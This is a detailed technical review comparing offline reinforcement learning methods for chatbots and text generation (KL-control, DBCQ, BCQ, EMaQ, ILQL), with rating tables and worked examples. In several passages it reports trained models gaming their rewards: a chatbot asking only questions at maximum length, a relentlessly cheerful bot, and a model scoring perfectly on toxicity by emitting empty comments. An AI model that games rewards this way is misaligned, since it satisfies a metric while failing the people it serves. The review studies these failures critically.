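Jaques and colleagues plotted the KL divergence between each policy and the prior during training. Without a KL penalty, the bots moved away from the prior quickly and kept moving. With KL-control, the divergence stayed lower throughout. As with the melodies, starting from pretrained weights did not prevent the drift.

Some of this drift would occur even if Q-learning worked perfectly. Training has to replace the language model's logits with expected rewards, which differ much less between tokens. When these values are used as logits, two tokens whose values differ by 0.5 get probabilities in a ratio of 1.6 to 1, whereas a language model often makes one token thousands of times more likely than another. Even correct action values would therefore spread probability over much of the vocabulary, far from the prior. The curves show that the unpenalized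 networks' outputs lost their information about ordinary language.

### What the bots wrote

A short conversation with Batch Q shows the result. When a user greets it, it answers with a string of fragments that begins "where did you get??" and continues about how exciting that sounds. When the user agrees to talk, it replies "where did you say to me?" and then repeats variations on "you are so good" for the rest of the reply. The KL-control bot answers the same greeting by wishing the user a great day. Its next reply is grammatical, but the bot says twice that it is excited and ignores the user's message.

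Jaques and colleagues conclude from the Batch Q conversation that the bot exploits the reward for questions by asking only questions and using the maximum number of tokens. They also conclude that it has begun to favor unrealistic phrases that do not appear in the recordings, and they attribute this to overestimated values. The questions alone are not evidence that the network's value estimates were wrong, because a network with perfectly accurate values would also exploit a badly designed reward.

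The scoring rules explain much of the reply. "Where" and a question mark earn the full reward for questions. "You are so good" presumably raises the sentiment score. The word "you" occurs seven times in the second reply, but it is on most lists of stop words, so repeating it would not lower the bot's reward.

The length is harder to explain by the rewards. A second question in the same reply adds no reward, and none of the eight scores directly rewards length, although a longer reply has more chances to share words with the user's message. The network may also overestimate the value of further tokens, which would favor continuing over stopping. This is a guess from one conversation, but overestimation would explain the unrealistic phrases better than the questions.

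### How people rated them

The researchers recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each talked to seven or eight bots for at least six turns, then rated the conversation on five scales from 1 to 7. "Relatedness" is how well the replies fitted what the user had said. The total is the sum of the five ratings, from 5 to 35. Each bot received 40 ratings, and the table gives 95% confidence intervals.

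| Bot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2.65 ± 0.46 | 3.83 ± 0.47 | 4.05 ± 0.52 | 2.43 ± 0.44 | 3.08 ± 0.53 | 16.03 ± 1.93 |
| DBCQ | 1.80 ± 0.41 | 1.49 ± 0.29 | 3.22 ± 0.57 | 1.56 ± 0.25 | 2.10 ± 0.37 | 10.17 ± 1.29 |
| Batch Q | 1.30 ± 0.19 | 2.85 ± 0.54 | 1.15 ± 0.13 | 1.23 ± 0.15 | 2.18 ± 0.55 | 8.70 ± 0.97 |
| Batch Q + MC | 1.53 ± 0.24 | 2.15 ± 0.37 | 1.60 ± 0.32 | 1.53 ± 0.28 | 2.58 ± 0.48 | 9.38 ± 1.31 |
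| KL-control Q | 2.23 ± 0.44 | 2.88 ± 0.41 | 2.65 ± 0.41 | 2.15 ± 0.39 | 2.28 ± 0.47 | 12.18 ± 1.59 |
| KL-control Ψ | 1.98 ± 0.44 | 2.73 ± 0.45 | 2.30 ± 0.42 | 1.90 ± 0.37 | 2.40 ± 0.44 | 11.30 ± 1.63 |

Batch Q was tolerably fluent but extremely repetitive. Its diversity rating of 1.15 means that at least 34 of the 40 raters gave it the lowest possible score. DBCQ had the highest diversity rating of the trained bots but by far the lowest fluency. People could barely make sense of what it wrote, although each of its tokens came from the prior, which they had rated the most fluent of all. A high diversity rating can evidently reflect random text as well as varied conversation, so it means little without the fluency rating.

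The KL-control bots did better than the other trained bots. Their total ratings differed significantly from those of the Batch Q and DBCQ bots in an analysis of variance (F = 7.328, p < 0.005). Some of the individual intervals still overlap, since KL-control Q's starts at 10.59 and DBCQ's ends at 11.46.

The prior scored highest on all five scales. The KL penalty reduced the damage that Q-learning did to conversation, but by these ratings the bots were still worse than before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did increase some of the reactions it rewarded, as people showed more positive sentiment and laughter with the KL-control bots than with the prior. In standard deviations from the average, their reactions scored 0.10 with KL-control Q and 0.25 with KL-control Ψ, compared with −0.04 with the prior. However, the prior received more upvotes.

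The evidence for the dropout minimum is weak. Jaques and colleagues say it modestly improved fluency, but the fluency rating fell from 2.85 to 2.15 when they added it to Batch Q. The total rating rose from 8.70 to 9.38, a difference well within the confidence intervals.

### Why the trained bots repeated themselves

The largest gap between the prior and the KL-control bots was in diversity. All the trained bots also repeated more words in the transcripts than the prior did, even though avoiding repetition made up 30% of the reward's weight. The researchers suggest that there were too few recordings, so the bots learned to produce only the narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards.

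The training rule could be responsible too. Taking a maximum over log-probabilities favors tokens with predictable continuations, as in the zero-reward calculation for melodies, and this would make KL-control Q less varied whatever the reward. But Ψ-learning removes that distortion through its entropy term, and people still rated KL-control Ψ slightly lower for diversity than KL-control Q, at 2.30 against 2.65, so the maximum can't be the whole explanation. Either the reward itself led the bots to a few kinds of reply, or the networks were too far from the exact solution for the entropy term to work as intended.

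The researchers trained eight more bots with KL-control Ψ and the dropout minimum, each on a single reward, and all of them had a higher total rating than the bot trained on the mixture. The bot penalized for repetition had the highest total of the eight, 15.48 ± 1.97, close to the prior's 16.03. Its empathy rating, 3.65, was above the prior's 3.08, though the intervals overlap. Its diversity rating was only 2.95, about the same as for the bots trained to elicit laughter or to share words with the user, so penalizing repetition did not particularly improve diversity.

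A bot can also succeed at its reward while people like it less. The bot trained only to express positive sentiment expressed more of it than the prior did, and people replied to it more positively, but its total rating (12.05) and diversity rating (1.88) were the lowest of the eight bots. This result can be explained without errors in the value estimates, since constant cheerfulness may be the best way to maximize that reward.

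### The larger base model

In the 2019 experiment, 90 participants gave 718 ratings. Each bot received 45 ratings. The base model was a VHRED with about 20 million extra parameters, which the researchers had trained to keep better track of sentiment and meaning.

| Bot | Fluency | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 4.34 ± 0.44 | 4.66 ± 0.49 | 18.59 ± 1.76 |
| DBCQ | 1.87 ± 0.34 | 3.13 ± 0.58 | 10.58 ± 1.55 |
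| Batch Q | 2.36 ± 0.42 | 2.20 ± 0.41 | 11.91 ± 1.58 |
| Batch Q + MC | 2.46 ± 0.44 | 2.46 ± 0.52 | 11.07 ± 1.82 |
| KL-control Q | 3.24 ± 0.47 | 3.42 ± 0.54 | 13.98 ± 1.81 |
| KL-control Ψ | 3.73 ± 0.53 | 2.82 ± 0.50 | 14.67 ± 1.82 |

The main results agree with those for the smaller model. The prior had the highest total, the KL-control bots came next, and DBCQ was the least fluent. Jaques and colleagues already noted in 2019 that no trained bot beat the prior on quality. KL-control Ψ was again rated less diverse than KL-control Q, although the intervals overlap in both experiments.

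However, DBCQ had a higher total than Batch Q with the smaller base model and a lower total with the larger one. Batch Q's printed total with the larger model seems to be a mistake, because its five ratings add up to 10.92 rather than 11.91. The corrected total is still higher than DBCQ's, but by only 0.34 points. The two experiments therefore don't reliably show which bot was worse overall. In both, DBCQ was less fluent and Batch Q was less diverse. The size of the difference in diversity is uncertain, since Batch Q's diversity rating was 1.15 in one experiment and 2.20 in the other. The cause of that change is unclear because the experiments differ in both the base model and the amount of data.

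### Checkpoints chosen by hand

Jaques and colleagues decided when to stop training by talking to the bots. They tried three stopping points for each bot and kept the version they liked best, which came from epoch 1,600 of 2,000 for KL-control Q and epoch 1,800 for KL-control Ψ. They tuned the reward weights the same way, trying three sets and using the chosen one for every bot. Stopping early limits how far an unpenalized bot can drift from the prior, so the versions of Batch Q and DBCQ that people rated may have been closer to it than the versions at the end of training. The shared reward weights may also have suited some training methods better than others.

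The bots were probably not trained much. Each trained for 2,000 epochs in about 30 minutes on a single graphics card, with 32 exchanges in a batch. If an epoch were a full pass through the recordings, this would require nearly 1,600 updates a second, which is implausible for a network of this size. An epoch may instead have been a single batch, in which case 2,000 epochs covered the data only about 1.4 times. The target network also moved only 0.5% of the way towards the Q-network at each update. Some value estimates may therefore have been wrong simply because the rewards had not yet propagated back through the replies.

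### The missing measurement of value error

Jaques and colleagues attribute DBCQ's failure to drift in its Q-network. As Q-learning moves the network away from the prior, they write, "the Q-estimates of language generated according to the prior become unrealistic", and the bot selects unrealistic tokens from the prior's suggestions. They describe the resulting replies as highly "diverse", or "random".

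The KL curves support the claim that the networks drifted, and the ratings show that DBCQ's replies were bad. The researchers link the two by proposing that the value estimates for the prior's language were wrong, but they did not directly test this by comparing the Q-network's estimates with the rewards that such language actually earned. Their explanation is plausible, but the same observations could arise if the estimates were accurate and the reward favored odd text. They also mention another possible cause, which is that DBCQ lacks the original method's network for adjusting sampled actions. That network may be critical to the original method's performance.

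The researchers could have tested much of this without new conversations. Programs can compute the components that make up 80% of the reward's weight from the user's message and the bot's reply. The researchers could have had the prior generate replies to recorded messages, then compared the programs' scores with the Q-network's estimates during each reply. Large errors would have supported their explanation, while small ones would have suggested that the problem lay in the rewards. Replies started by the prior and finished by the trained bot would also have helped separate extrapolation error from policy mismatch.

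### CartPole and Acrobot

The same paper tests the methods on two standard control problems, where DBCQ did much better. In CartPole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. In Acrobot, it swings a two-part arm upwards. The researchers trained an ordinary Q-learning agent on each problem for 20,000 steps, recorded what it did, and trained the other agents on the recordings. A separate network learned to predict the recorded agent's actions and served as the prior. The researchers ran each comparison 50 times with different random seeds, in four conditions:

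- Full buffer: the agents learned from everything recorded during training.
- Concurrent: they saw a moving window of the latest 1,000 steps, in the original order.
- Expert: they saw only the last 10,000 steps, after the recorded agent had typically mastered the problem.
- Noisy: the recorded agent had acted at random 30% of the time.

With expert recordings, Batch Q failed to learn CartPole. The researchers attribute this to extrapolation error, because an expert's recordings contain few examples of the states and actions a learner needs to avoid. In every condition, DBCQ matched or beat both Batch Q and simple imitation, which samples actions directly from the prior. DBCQ did less well when the recorded agent was noisy, because it could choose only among actions sampled from a poor prior. The version with KL-control performed best.

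Drawing candidates from a good prior was enough to keep DBCQ from ever doing worse than simple imitation in CartPole, but not in dialogue. The counterpart of imitation there is the prior itself, and DBCQ scored 5.86 points below it in the 2020 chatbot ratings.

One difference between CartPole and dialogue is the number of actions. CartPole has two, and DBCQ drew two samples from the prior before each choice. If the prior gives one action a probability of 95%, both samples are the same action in 90.5% of cases, and the value estimates have no influence on the choice. Even when the samples differ, the recordings are likely to contain both actions in similar states, so the network has been trained on the results of each. A chatbot choosing among 20,000 tokens will usually draw several different candidates where many wordings are possible, and the recordings don't show what most of them lead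 to. Its value estimates therefore decide the choice far more often, and they are based on far less data.

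## Why choosing among the original model's samples produced random text

DBCQ generated only tokens sampled from the prior, yet its replies were much less fluent than the prior's own. This can happen because ten samples from a language model are more likely than one to include an unsuitable token, and an unreliable value estimate may well rank that token highest.

### The original method for robots

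Fujimoto and colleagues designed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) to restrict an agent to actions whose consequences appear in the recorded data. They first considered a simple setting where a table holds one value for each state and action. There, BCQ uses the usual Q-learning update but takes the maximum only over actions that the data contain for the next state. They prove that if each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and the recordings consist of whole episodes, the learned values have no extrapolation error. Under the same conditions, the resulting policy does at least as well from any recorded state as the policy that made the recordings.

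Applied literally to a chatbot, this rule would be useless. Most partial texts occur only once in the recordings, followed by a single token, so the bot could only recite recorded replies. Robots have a similar problem, since they never make exactly the same movement twice. BCQ therefore allows actions that resemble the recorded ones, and picks a movement in three steps:

1. A generative model, trained on the recordings, proposes ten movements that the recorded agent might have made in this state.
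2. A perturbation network adjusts each movement within a fixed range, −Φ to Φ, to raise its estimated value.
3. The Q-network scores the adjusted movements, and the robot makes the one with the highest score.

The training target uses the highest value among candidates from the same procedure. BCQ trains two Q-networks and values each candidate by a weighted average of their estimates, with 0.75 on the lower and 0.25 on the higher. BCQ imitates the data when it has one candidate and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning when it has unlimited candidates and a wide enough range of adjustment.

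The generative model turns a random vector into a movement. Fujimoto and colleagues draw each entry of that vector from a standard normal distribution and clip it to between −0.5 and 0.5, which changes about 62% of entries. The clipping keeps the candidate movements close to typical recorded ones.

In simulated robot tasks, BCQ always matched or beat the policy that had collected the data, and its value estimates stayed stable. With slightly different settings, the estimates sometimes became unstable in one task, perhaps because the generative model had proposed movements unlike those in the data. The robot still performed well, which Fujimoto and colleagues attribute to the imitation built into the method. Ten movements that all resemble an expert's are often similar to one another, so a bad choice among them does little harm, whereas ten tokens sampled from a language model can be completely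 different words.

### What the dialogue version changed

DBCQ samples tokens a₁, a₂, … from the prior, without perturbing them, and outputs the one with the highest Q(s, aᵢ). Jaques and colleagues used the pretrained language model as the prior because they thought there were too few recordings to teach a new model which tokens are likely.

BCQ's generative model has to propose actions that are plausible and whose results the data cover. The pretrained model was surely better at modeling plausible language, but its training on Reddit provided no information about what the data cover. The recordings came from other bots, so a token that is natural on Reddit may never occur in a similar context in them. The proof for the table of values does not apply to such a token.

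The published formula for DBCQ also samples from the prior's whole distribution, with no equivalent of the clipping that kept the robot's candidates typical.

### Ten draws and an unreliable choice

As an invented example, suppose the prior gives one good token a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among 1,000 unsuitable tokens. A single draw is then the good token 90% of the time.

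Now suppose we draw ten tokens and keep the one with the highest value estimate. If the estimates are pure noise, each distinct candidate is equally likely to have the highest. Repeats of the good token all have the same estimate, so they count as one candidate. If k of the ten draws are rare tokens, the good token is one of k + 1 candidates, and we keep it with probability 1/(k + 1). The table ignores the small chance of drawing the same rare token twice.

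| Rare tokens drawn | Probability | Chance that the good token wins | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.349 | 1 | 0.349 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 1/2 | 0.194 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 1/3 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 1/4 | 0.014 |
| 4 or more | 0.013 | 1/5 or less | 0.002 |

The products add up to (1 − 0.9¹¹)/(11 × 0.1), or about 0.624. The good token's chance has fallen from 90% to about 62%, even though the noise favors no particular token.

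If the network overvalues the rare tokens, one of them is chosen whenever any are among the candidates. A good token is then chosen only if all ten draws are good. With a 90% chance per draw, the probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Over a reply of ten such tokens, sampling from the prior would produce one unsuitable token on average, choosing by noise would produce 3.8, and choosing by inflated estimates would produce 6.5. Actual replies would probably deteriorate faster, because each unsuitable token becomes part of the text that the prior continues.

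### Random with candidates, repetitive without them

The same bad estimates can produce random or repetitive text, depending on how the bot uses them. Suppose all 1,000 rare tokens have nearly the same inflated estimate, with one slightly higher than the rest. A greedy bot, which always takes the highest estimate in the whole vocabulary, writes that token every time, so the entropy of its choice is 0. Under candidate selection, that token is among the ten draws only 0.1% of the time, so the bot usually picks another rare token that happened to be drawn. The entropy is then about 5.1, compared with 1.0 for the prior and a maximum of 6.9 for 1,001 tokens.

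This fits the difference between the two bots. Batch Q, which wasn't limited to tokens sampled from the prior, repeated itself, perhaps because the same few tokens had inflated estimates in many contexts. DBCQ could repeat an overrated token only if that token was sampled from the prior again. People rated DBCQ as more diverse than Batch Q in both experiments, but less diverse than the prior. The example's output would have much higher entropy than the prior's, so the raters were evidently judging something other than unpredictability.

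### How training could spoil the ranking

The starting weights give some support to Jaques and colleagues' explanation that drift from the prior made the value estimates unrealistic. Before training, the Q-network ranks candidates by their probability under the prior. In the example, DBCQ would therefore output the good token unless all ten draws were rare, which has a one in ten billion chance. Untrained DBCQ would be much less random than the prior, so random text can appear only after training has destroyed this ranking.

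Training could also make the network overvalue rare tokens. Suppose the logits, which serve as the initial estimates, are 12 for the good token and about 3 for the rare ones, while the total reward for a reply is at most 1. The good token occurs in the recordings, so training lowers its estimate to, say, 0.5. The rare tokens don't occur there, so their estimates might stay near 3. A rare token would then be chosen over the good one whenever it was sampled from the prior. If the rare tokens' logits had started at −9, the good token would still have the higher estimate. The overall level of the logits is arbitrary, so the outcome could differ from one pretrained model to another. Nobody has reported checking whether this happened in DBCQ, and changes to shared weights could have lowered the rare tokens' estimates too.

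In the KL-control bots, the value still included the token's log-probability under the prior. In the example, the good token's log-probability is 9.1 higher than a rare token's, so the rare token would be chosen only if the rest of its estimate had an error of more than 9.1. DBCQ chooses the candidate with the highest estimated value, however small its lead.

### The missing perturbation

Other experiments make it unlikely that DBCQ failed because it lacked a perturbation network, a cause Jaques and colleagues had thought possible. Fujimoto and colleagues had already found, using recordings of an expert robot, that letting the network adjust actions more made performance worse and value estimates less stable. *EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) then removed the network.

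EMaQ (Expected-Max Q-Learning) draws N actions from a model of the recorded behavior and picks the one with the highest value estimate. In simulated robot tasks it was generally competitive with BCQ and sometimes far better. In one maze task EMaQ scored 91.0, BCQ 25.5 and plain imitation 59.0, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. BCQ scored higher, 43.8 to 27.9, in a task with a robotic hand and a pen. Candidate selection therefore does not always need BCQ's perturbation, though the actions here are again continuous movements rather than words.

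The model that generated the candidates mattered more. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared two generative models of the recorded behavior. One was a variational autoencoder, the type that BCQ uses, and the other generated each movement one dimension at a time. The robot performed almost equally well with either model when it only imitated the data, but the autoencoder gave much worse results when EMaQ chose among the models' samples. A model can evidently act well on its own and still be a poor source of candidates, as was also true of the prior in dialogue.

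### The number of draws

Neither dialogue paper states how many tokens the chatbot drew before each choice. The 2020 paper gives a number only for the control problems, where DBCQ drew two samples. In the example, the number of tokens drawn greatly affects the good token's chance.

| Draws | Estimates are noise | Rare tokens overvalued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 81% |
| 5 | 78% | 59% |
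| 10 | 62% | 35% |
| 50 | 20% | 0.5% |

With two draws, noise does no harm, because choosing between them by noise picks one at random, which gives the same result on average as keeping the first. If the chatbot also drew only two tokens, noise alone could not explain its poor fluency, and the network must have systematically preferred unsuitable tokens. With ten or more draws, noise would be enough to explain it. The number of draws also matters for later language agents that choose among a frozen model's samples.

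Ghasemipour and colleagues tested EMaQ with 5 to 400 draws on standard robot tasks. In theory, more draws should never make the policy worse, and performance did rise with the number of draws in many settings. But it tended to fall when the data mixed recordings of a half-trained and a fully trained robot. They suspect errors in the value estimates, since more draws make it more likely that the candidates include an action unlike the data. Five draws were often enough for a large improvement over imitation. In one task, choosing the best of five random movements at each step raised a simulated running robot's score from 0 to 2,000.

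### A mismatch between training and selection

A network can also learn values that assume a different selection rule from the one the bot uses. Suppose the next state offers token A, with a prior probability of 0.9 and a value of 0.2, and token B, with a probability of 0.1 and a value of 1. A bot that samples once gets 0.28 on average. A bot that keeps the best of ten samples averages 0.72, because B is among them 65% of the time. If training instead used the maximum over both tokens, which is 1, but the bot kept the best of ten, the training target would be 0.28 too high even if the values of A and B were exact.

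EMaQ avoids this mismatch by using the same N in both places. Its training target is

r + γ · E[ max of Q(s′, a′) over N draws from μ ]

where μ is the model of the recorded behavior and E is the average over possible sets of draws. With N = 1, the target evaluates μ itself. As N grows, it approaches Q-learning restricted to actions that μ can produce. For a table of values, Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the exact values of the policy that draws N actions and keeps the best.

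DBCQ probably sampled candidates during training as well as during selection. Jaques and colleagues describe BCQ as doing both and present DBCQ as an adaptation of it, although they give a formula only for selection. That formula omits the minimum over dropout passes that makes the training target pessimistic, so the bot could still choose a token whose estimate varies widely between passes. The original BCQ also selects actions using a single Q-network without taking a minimum, and it performed well, so this omission is unlikely to be the main cause of the random text.

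Matching the two rules would still not have solved DBCQ's problem with unrecorded tokens. The proof for EMaQ assumes that updates reach every state and action, but dialogue recordings provide no reward for most of the candidates, and training with the right N does not add the missing rewards.

### Too few recordings

More data would presumably have improved the estimates, but the shortage of data cannot be the only reason for the failure. The KL-control bots were trained on the same recordings and wrote more fluently. The 2020 experiment had about three times as many exchanges as the 2019 one, yet DBCQ's fluency rating was still 2.3 points below its prior's, compared with 2.5 points in 2019. This is only weak evidence that more data of the same kind would not have helped much, because the base model also changed.

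The shortage of data and the drift of the Q-network probably combine to produce the random text. Training shifts many value estimates, and there are too few recordings to correct them. Selecting among candidates by these estimates then overrides the prior.

### A threshold instead of draws

Jaques and colleagues thank Fujimoto for approving DBCQ in correspondence. Later in 2019, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, called it a "naïve variant" and published a different version for discrete actions. This version does not sample candidates. It computes the probability of every action under a generative model G, keeps each action a for which

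G(a) / max G(a′) > τ

and takes the one with the highest value estimate. The same restriction applies in the training target. With τ = 0, the rule becomes ordinary Q-learning, and as τ approaches 1, it becomes imitation of the most likely action. They used τ = 0.3, as did *d3rlpy* (2021), a software library for offline reinforcement learning, in its own Atari tests.

In the example, the threshold is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Each rare token has a probability of 0.0001, so the rule always picks the good token, however bad the value estimates are. The threshold applies to each token separately, but ten draws include at least one rare token 65% of the time because that chance depends on the rare tokens' combined probability.

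The value estimates still affect the choice when many tokens are suitable. Suppose 20 suitable tokens have a probability of 0.04 each and 1,000 unsuitable ones share the remaining 0.2. The threshold is now 0.012, so only the 20 suitable tokens remain, and the value estimates determine which one is chosen. If the candidates were instead ten samples from the original model, they would include at least one unsuitable token 89% of the time.

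Fujimoto and colleagues tested this version on nine Atari games, using 10 million recorded steps from one partly trained agent. It beat every other method in all nine, including KL-control with Ψ-learning and the dropout minimum. KL-control often started well and then failed as its value estimates diverged downwards. In most games, however, this version only played as well as the recorded agent did when that agent made no deliberate random moves. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the result as closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning.

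The discount may have contributed to that divergence. If the minimum over dropout passes lowers every next-state value by the same amount, the error accumulates to 99 times that amount at the Atari discount of 0.99, but only to the amount itself at the chatbots' discount of 0.5. These figures are calculated from the update rule, and nobody has tested them on those networks.

The Atari ranking therefore does not show that a threshold would have beaten KL-control in dialogue. The Atari experiments also used a generative model trained on the recordings themselves, so an action above the threshold was probably covered by the data. A threshold based on a pretrained language model would remove implausible tokens but could keep plausible ones that never appear in the recorded dialogue. The bot would probably write much more fluently than DBCQ. However, it could become repetitive, as Batch Q did,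 because it would always choose the remaining token with the highest value estimate.

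## A frozen language model steered by separate value heads

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) present ILQL in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. The method uses value estimates from a separate network to raise or lower the probability that a frozen language model gives each token. The language model's probabilities therefore influence every choice of token, rather than only being used to cut off unlikely tokens with a threshold. Because the language model is frozen, training the values cannot damage it, although wrong values can still make the text worse.

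### What stays fixed and what is trained

ILQL uses three networks, all based on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The behaviour model learns to predict the next token in the recorded text and then stays fixed. The value network is a second copy of GPT-2 with three heads, each a small two-layer network on top of the shared one. Two heads each output an action value for every token, and the third outputs one state value. Training uses the lower of the two action values from the last network, called the target network.

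ILQL's value heads are new, so unlike the chatbots' Q-networks, they don't inherit the arbitrary level of a language model's logits. But ILQL requires more computation. Snell and colleagues report that training takes about twice as long as supervised learning, and two networks have to run whenever the model generates text.

### An expectile instead of a maximum

ILQL trains Q(s, a) towards r + γ · V(s′), so its target contains no maximum over the vocabulary. The state value V has to supply a substitute, and it learns only from tokens that occur in the data. Its loss is

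L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 if V is above Q and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when V is below Q as when it is above, which pulls V towards the Q-values of the better recorded tokens. The value that minimizes this loss is called an expectile.

Suppose that in some state the recorded token is sometimes a good one, worth 1, and otherwise a bad one, worth 0. V then settles at these levels:

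| How often the good token occurs | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the purpose of the method. If "purple" never follows "good" in the data, the estimate of 3 for "purple" has no effect on V, so bootstrapping can't pass the error back to earlier tokens. However, most partial texts occur only once, and the expectile of a single value is that value, so V can exceed the average only because the network gives similar texts similar values.

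With τ = 0.5, V is the plain average, and the values estimate how well the behaviour model itself would do. Snell and colleagues call this version single-step RL and use it as a comparison. For ILQL, they use τ between 0.6 and 0.9.

### Reweighting the behaviour model

When ILQL writes, it picks tokens according to

π(a) ∝ p(a) · exp( β · (Q(s, a) − V(s)) )

where p is the behaviour model and β sets the weight of the values. The difference Q − V is the advantage of a token. Since V is the same for every token in a given state, it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, and only differences in Q matter.

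This is the form of G-learning, with β · Q in place of G, but the values differ. G-learning estimates values assuming the reweighted policy writes the rest of the text, whereas ILQL estimates them for a policy that favors the better recorded tokens. The user chooses β after training, so one value network works with any β, but the policy it evaluates doesn't fully match the one that writes the text. With a small β, the model picks good tokens less often than the evaluated policy would.

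### A rare token with an inflated advantage

Snell and colleagues point out a weakness in this rule. A behaviour model gives a little probability even to extremely unlikely tokens, and the Q and V estimates for such tokens may be wrong because the data don't cover them. Take three tokens, the last of which is unsuitable but has an inflated advantage:

| Probability under p | Advantage | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 4 |
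|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 64% | 13% |
| 0.29 | 0.2 | 32% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 4% | 75% |

At β = 4, the rare token's weight is 0.01 · e⁶, or about 4.03, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for the others. The policy's KL divergence from the behaviour model rises from 0.03 at β = 1 to 2.9 at β = 4, so freezing the language model's weights doesn't keep the policy close to that model.

The behaviour model protects less as β grows. The most common token is 70 times as likely as the rare one, so the rare token becomes more likely once β times its advantage exceeds ln 70, or 4.25. That requires an advantage of 1.06 at β = 4 but only 0.27 at β = 16. Snell and colleagues used both values of β in tasks where one bad turn lost 1 or 2 points.

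Two kinds of remedy are possible. The first is to reduce the probability that the behaviour model gives to unlikely tokens. Top-p filtering keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach some cutoff, and a cutoff of 0.95 would remove the rare token here. Lowering the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens less likely without removing them. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which reduces the rare token's share at β = 4 from 75% to about 6%.

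The other remedy, which they preferred because it needed less tuning when generating text, lowers the wrong values during training. They add a conservative term to the loss:

−α · ln( exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′) )

Here a is the recorded token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The term raises the recorded token's value and lowers the others, the highest of these most. If it brought the rare token's advantage down from 1.5 to −0.5, that token's probability at β = 4 would be 0.1%.

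This expression is also the ordinary loss for next-token prediction, with Q as the logits. The conservative term therefore mixes likelihood into the action values and lowers the value of any token missing from the data, even a good one. Q-SFT, a later method, represents the values with a language model's own probabilities.

### Questions about pictures

One test used Visual Dialogue, a game in which the model asks questions about an image and a simulated partner answers. The model loses 1 point each turn until a program can identify the image well enough from the conversation. A second version of the reward also subtracts 2 points whenever the partner answers exactly "yes" or "no", and a third penalizes a broader set of uninformative answers.

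| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Broader penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step RL | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Fine-tuning on the best recordings | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Behaviour model | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

ILQL did no better than the others on the standard reward, for which the recorded conversations were already close to optimal. It did better than them when the researchers changed the reward. The agents learned to ask about colors and numbers instead, sometimes repeatedly. In one conversation under the broader penalty, the model asks about the color of people's shirts and trousers, then asks both questions again. None of the three rewards penalizes repetition directly, so the repetition doesn't necessarily come from a fault in the values.

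The scores of −5.21 and −5.57 come from β = ∞, where the model always outputs the token with the highest Q and ignores the behaviour model. With the behaviour model included and β = 16, the yes/no score was almost the same, at −5.69. The frozen model therefore cannot explain ILQL's success on that reward.

The conservative term probably explains this. Its weight α was 1.0 in Visual Dialogue, enough for the Q heads to learn a good deal about which words people use. In the word game Wordle, α was 0.0001, and a policy that chose by Q alone lost every game. The Wordle networks also started from random weights, so α is not the only difference. But the contrast suggests that either a frozen model beside the values or a term in their training has to supply the likelihood of ordinary text.

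### Wordle and Reddit comments

With the behaviour model included, ILQL played Wordle well. The researchers reconstructed games from results posted on Twitter and gave −1 for each wrong guess. ILQL scored −2.13, single-step RL −2.23 and the behaviour model −2.61.

The Reddit experiment, which used 4 million comments, shows the effect of a large β more clearly. In the toxicity task, a comment received a reward of 0 if an automatic filter rated it harmless, −5 if moderately toxic and −10 if toxic. The table gives the average reward and the estimated entropy of the model's output in nats.

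| Setting | Reward | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | −3.51 | 138 |
| ILQL, β = 1 | −2.15 | 290 |
| ILQL, β = 4 | −0.47 | 151 |
| ILQL, β = 8 | −0.12 | 79 |
| ILQL, β = 16 | −0.01 | 15 |
| ILQL, β = 32 | 0.00 | 2 |

ILQL reached its perfect score only when its output had become nearly deterministic. Consistent with the entropy figures, people found a set of comments written at β = 4 more diverse than a set written at β = 32 in 282 of 289 comparisons. They rated as toxic 43 of 159 comments from the behaviour model, 4 of 164 at β = 4 and none of 164 at β = 32. Most of the reduction in toxicity was thus available at β = 4, without the loss of variety seen at β = 32.

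The entropy at β = 1 is about twice that of the behaviour model. This could be because the comments are longer or because probability moves to unlikely tokens with inflated advantages.

A model can also earn a perfect reward and still fail completely at the task. Single-step RL scored 0.00 for toxicity at β = 32, but its output had no measurable similarity to the human comments, probably because it consisted mostly of empty comments, which are never toxic.

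When the models learned from real upvotes, ILQL scored 9.83 out of 10 and single-step RL scored 6.23. Raising β from 1 to 8 increased ILQL's score from 6.29 to 9.05 but reduced the single-step score to 0.09. Policy mismatch could be responsible, since single-step values assume that the behaviour model will write the rest, which becomes less true as β grows. However, the single-step model's entropy had fallen to zero, and the scores came from a separate network trained to predict votes. A model that writes one fixed comment under each post can score very high or very low depending on how that network scores a few phrases.

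### Changing one part at a time

Snell and colleagues replaced parts of ILQL in the yes/no task. A version of conservative Q-learning that takes the maximum over the whole vocabulary scored −7.32 at its best, against −5.57 for ILQL. It was also sensitive to α, the weight of the conservative term, and its best score was −10.08 with α = 0.1 and −11.76 with α = 10. Penalizing tokens that were not in the data evidently did not make it safe to take the maximum over the whole vocabulary.

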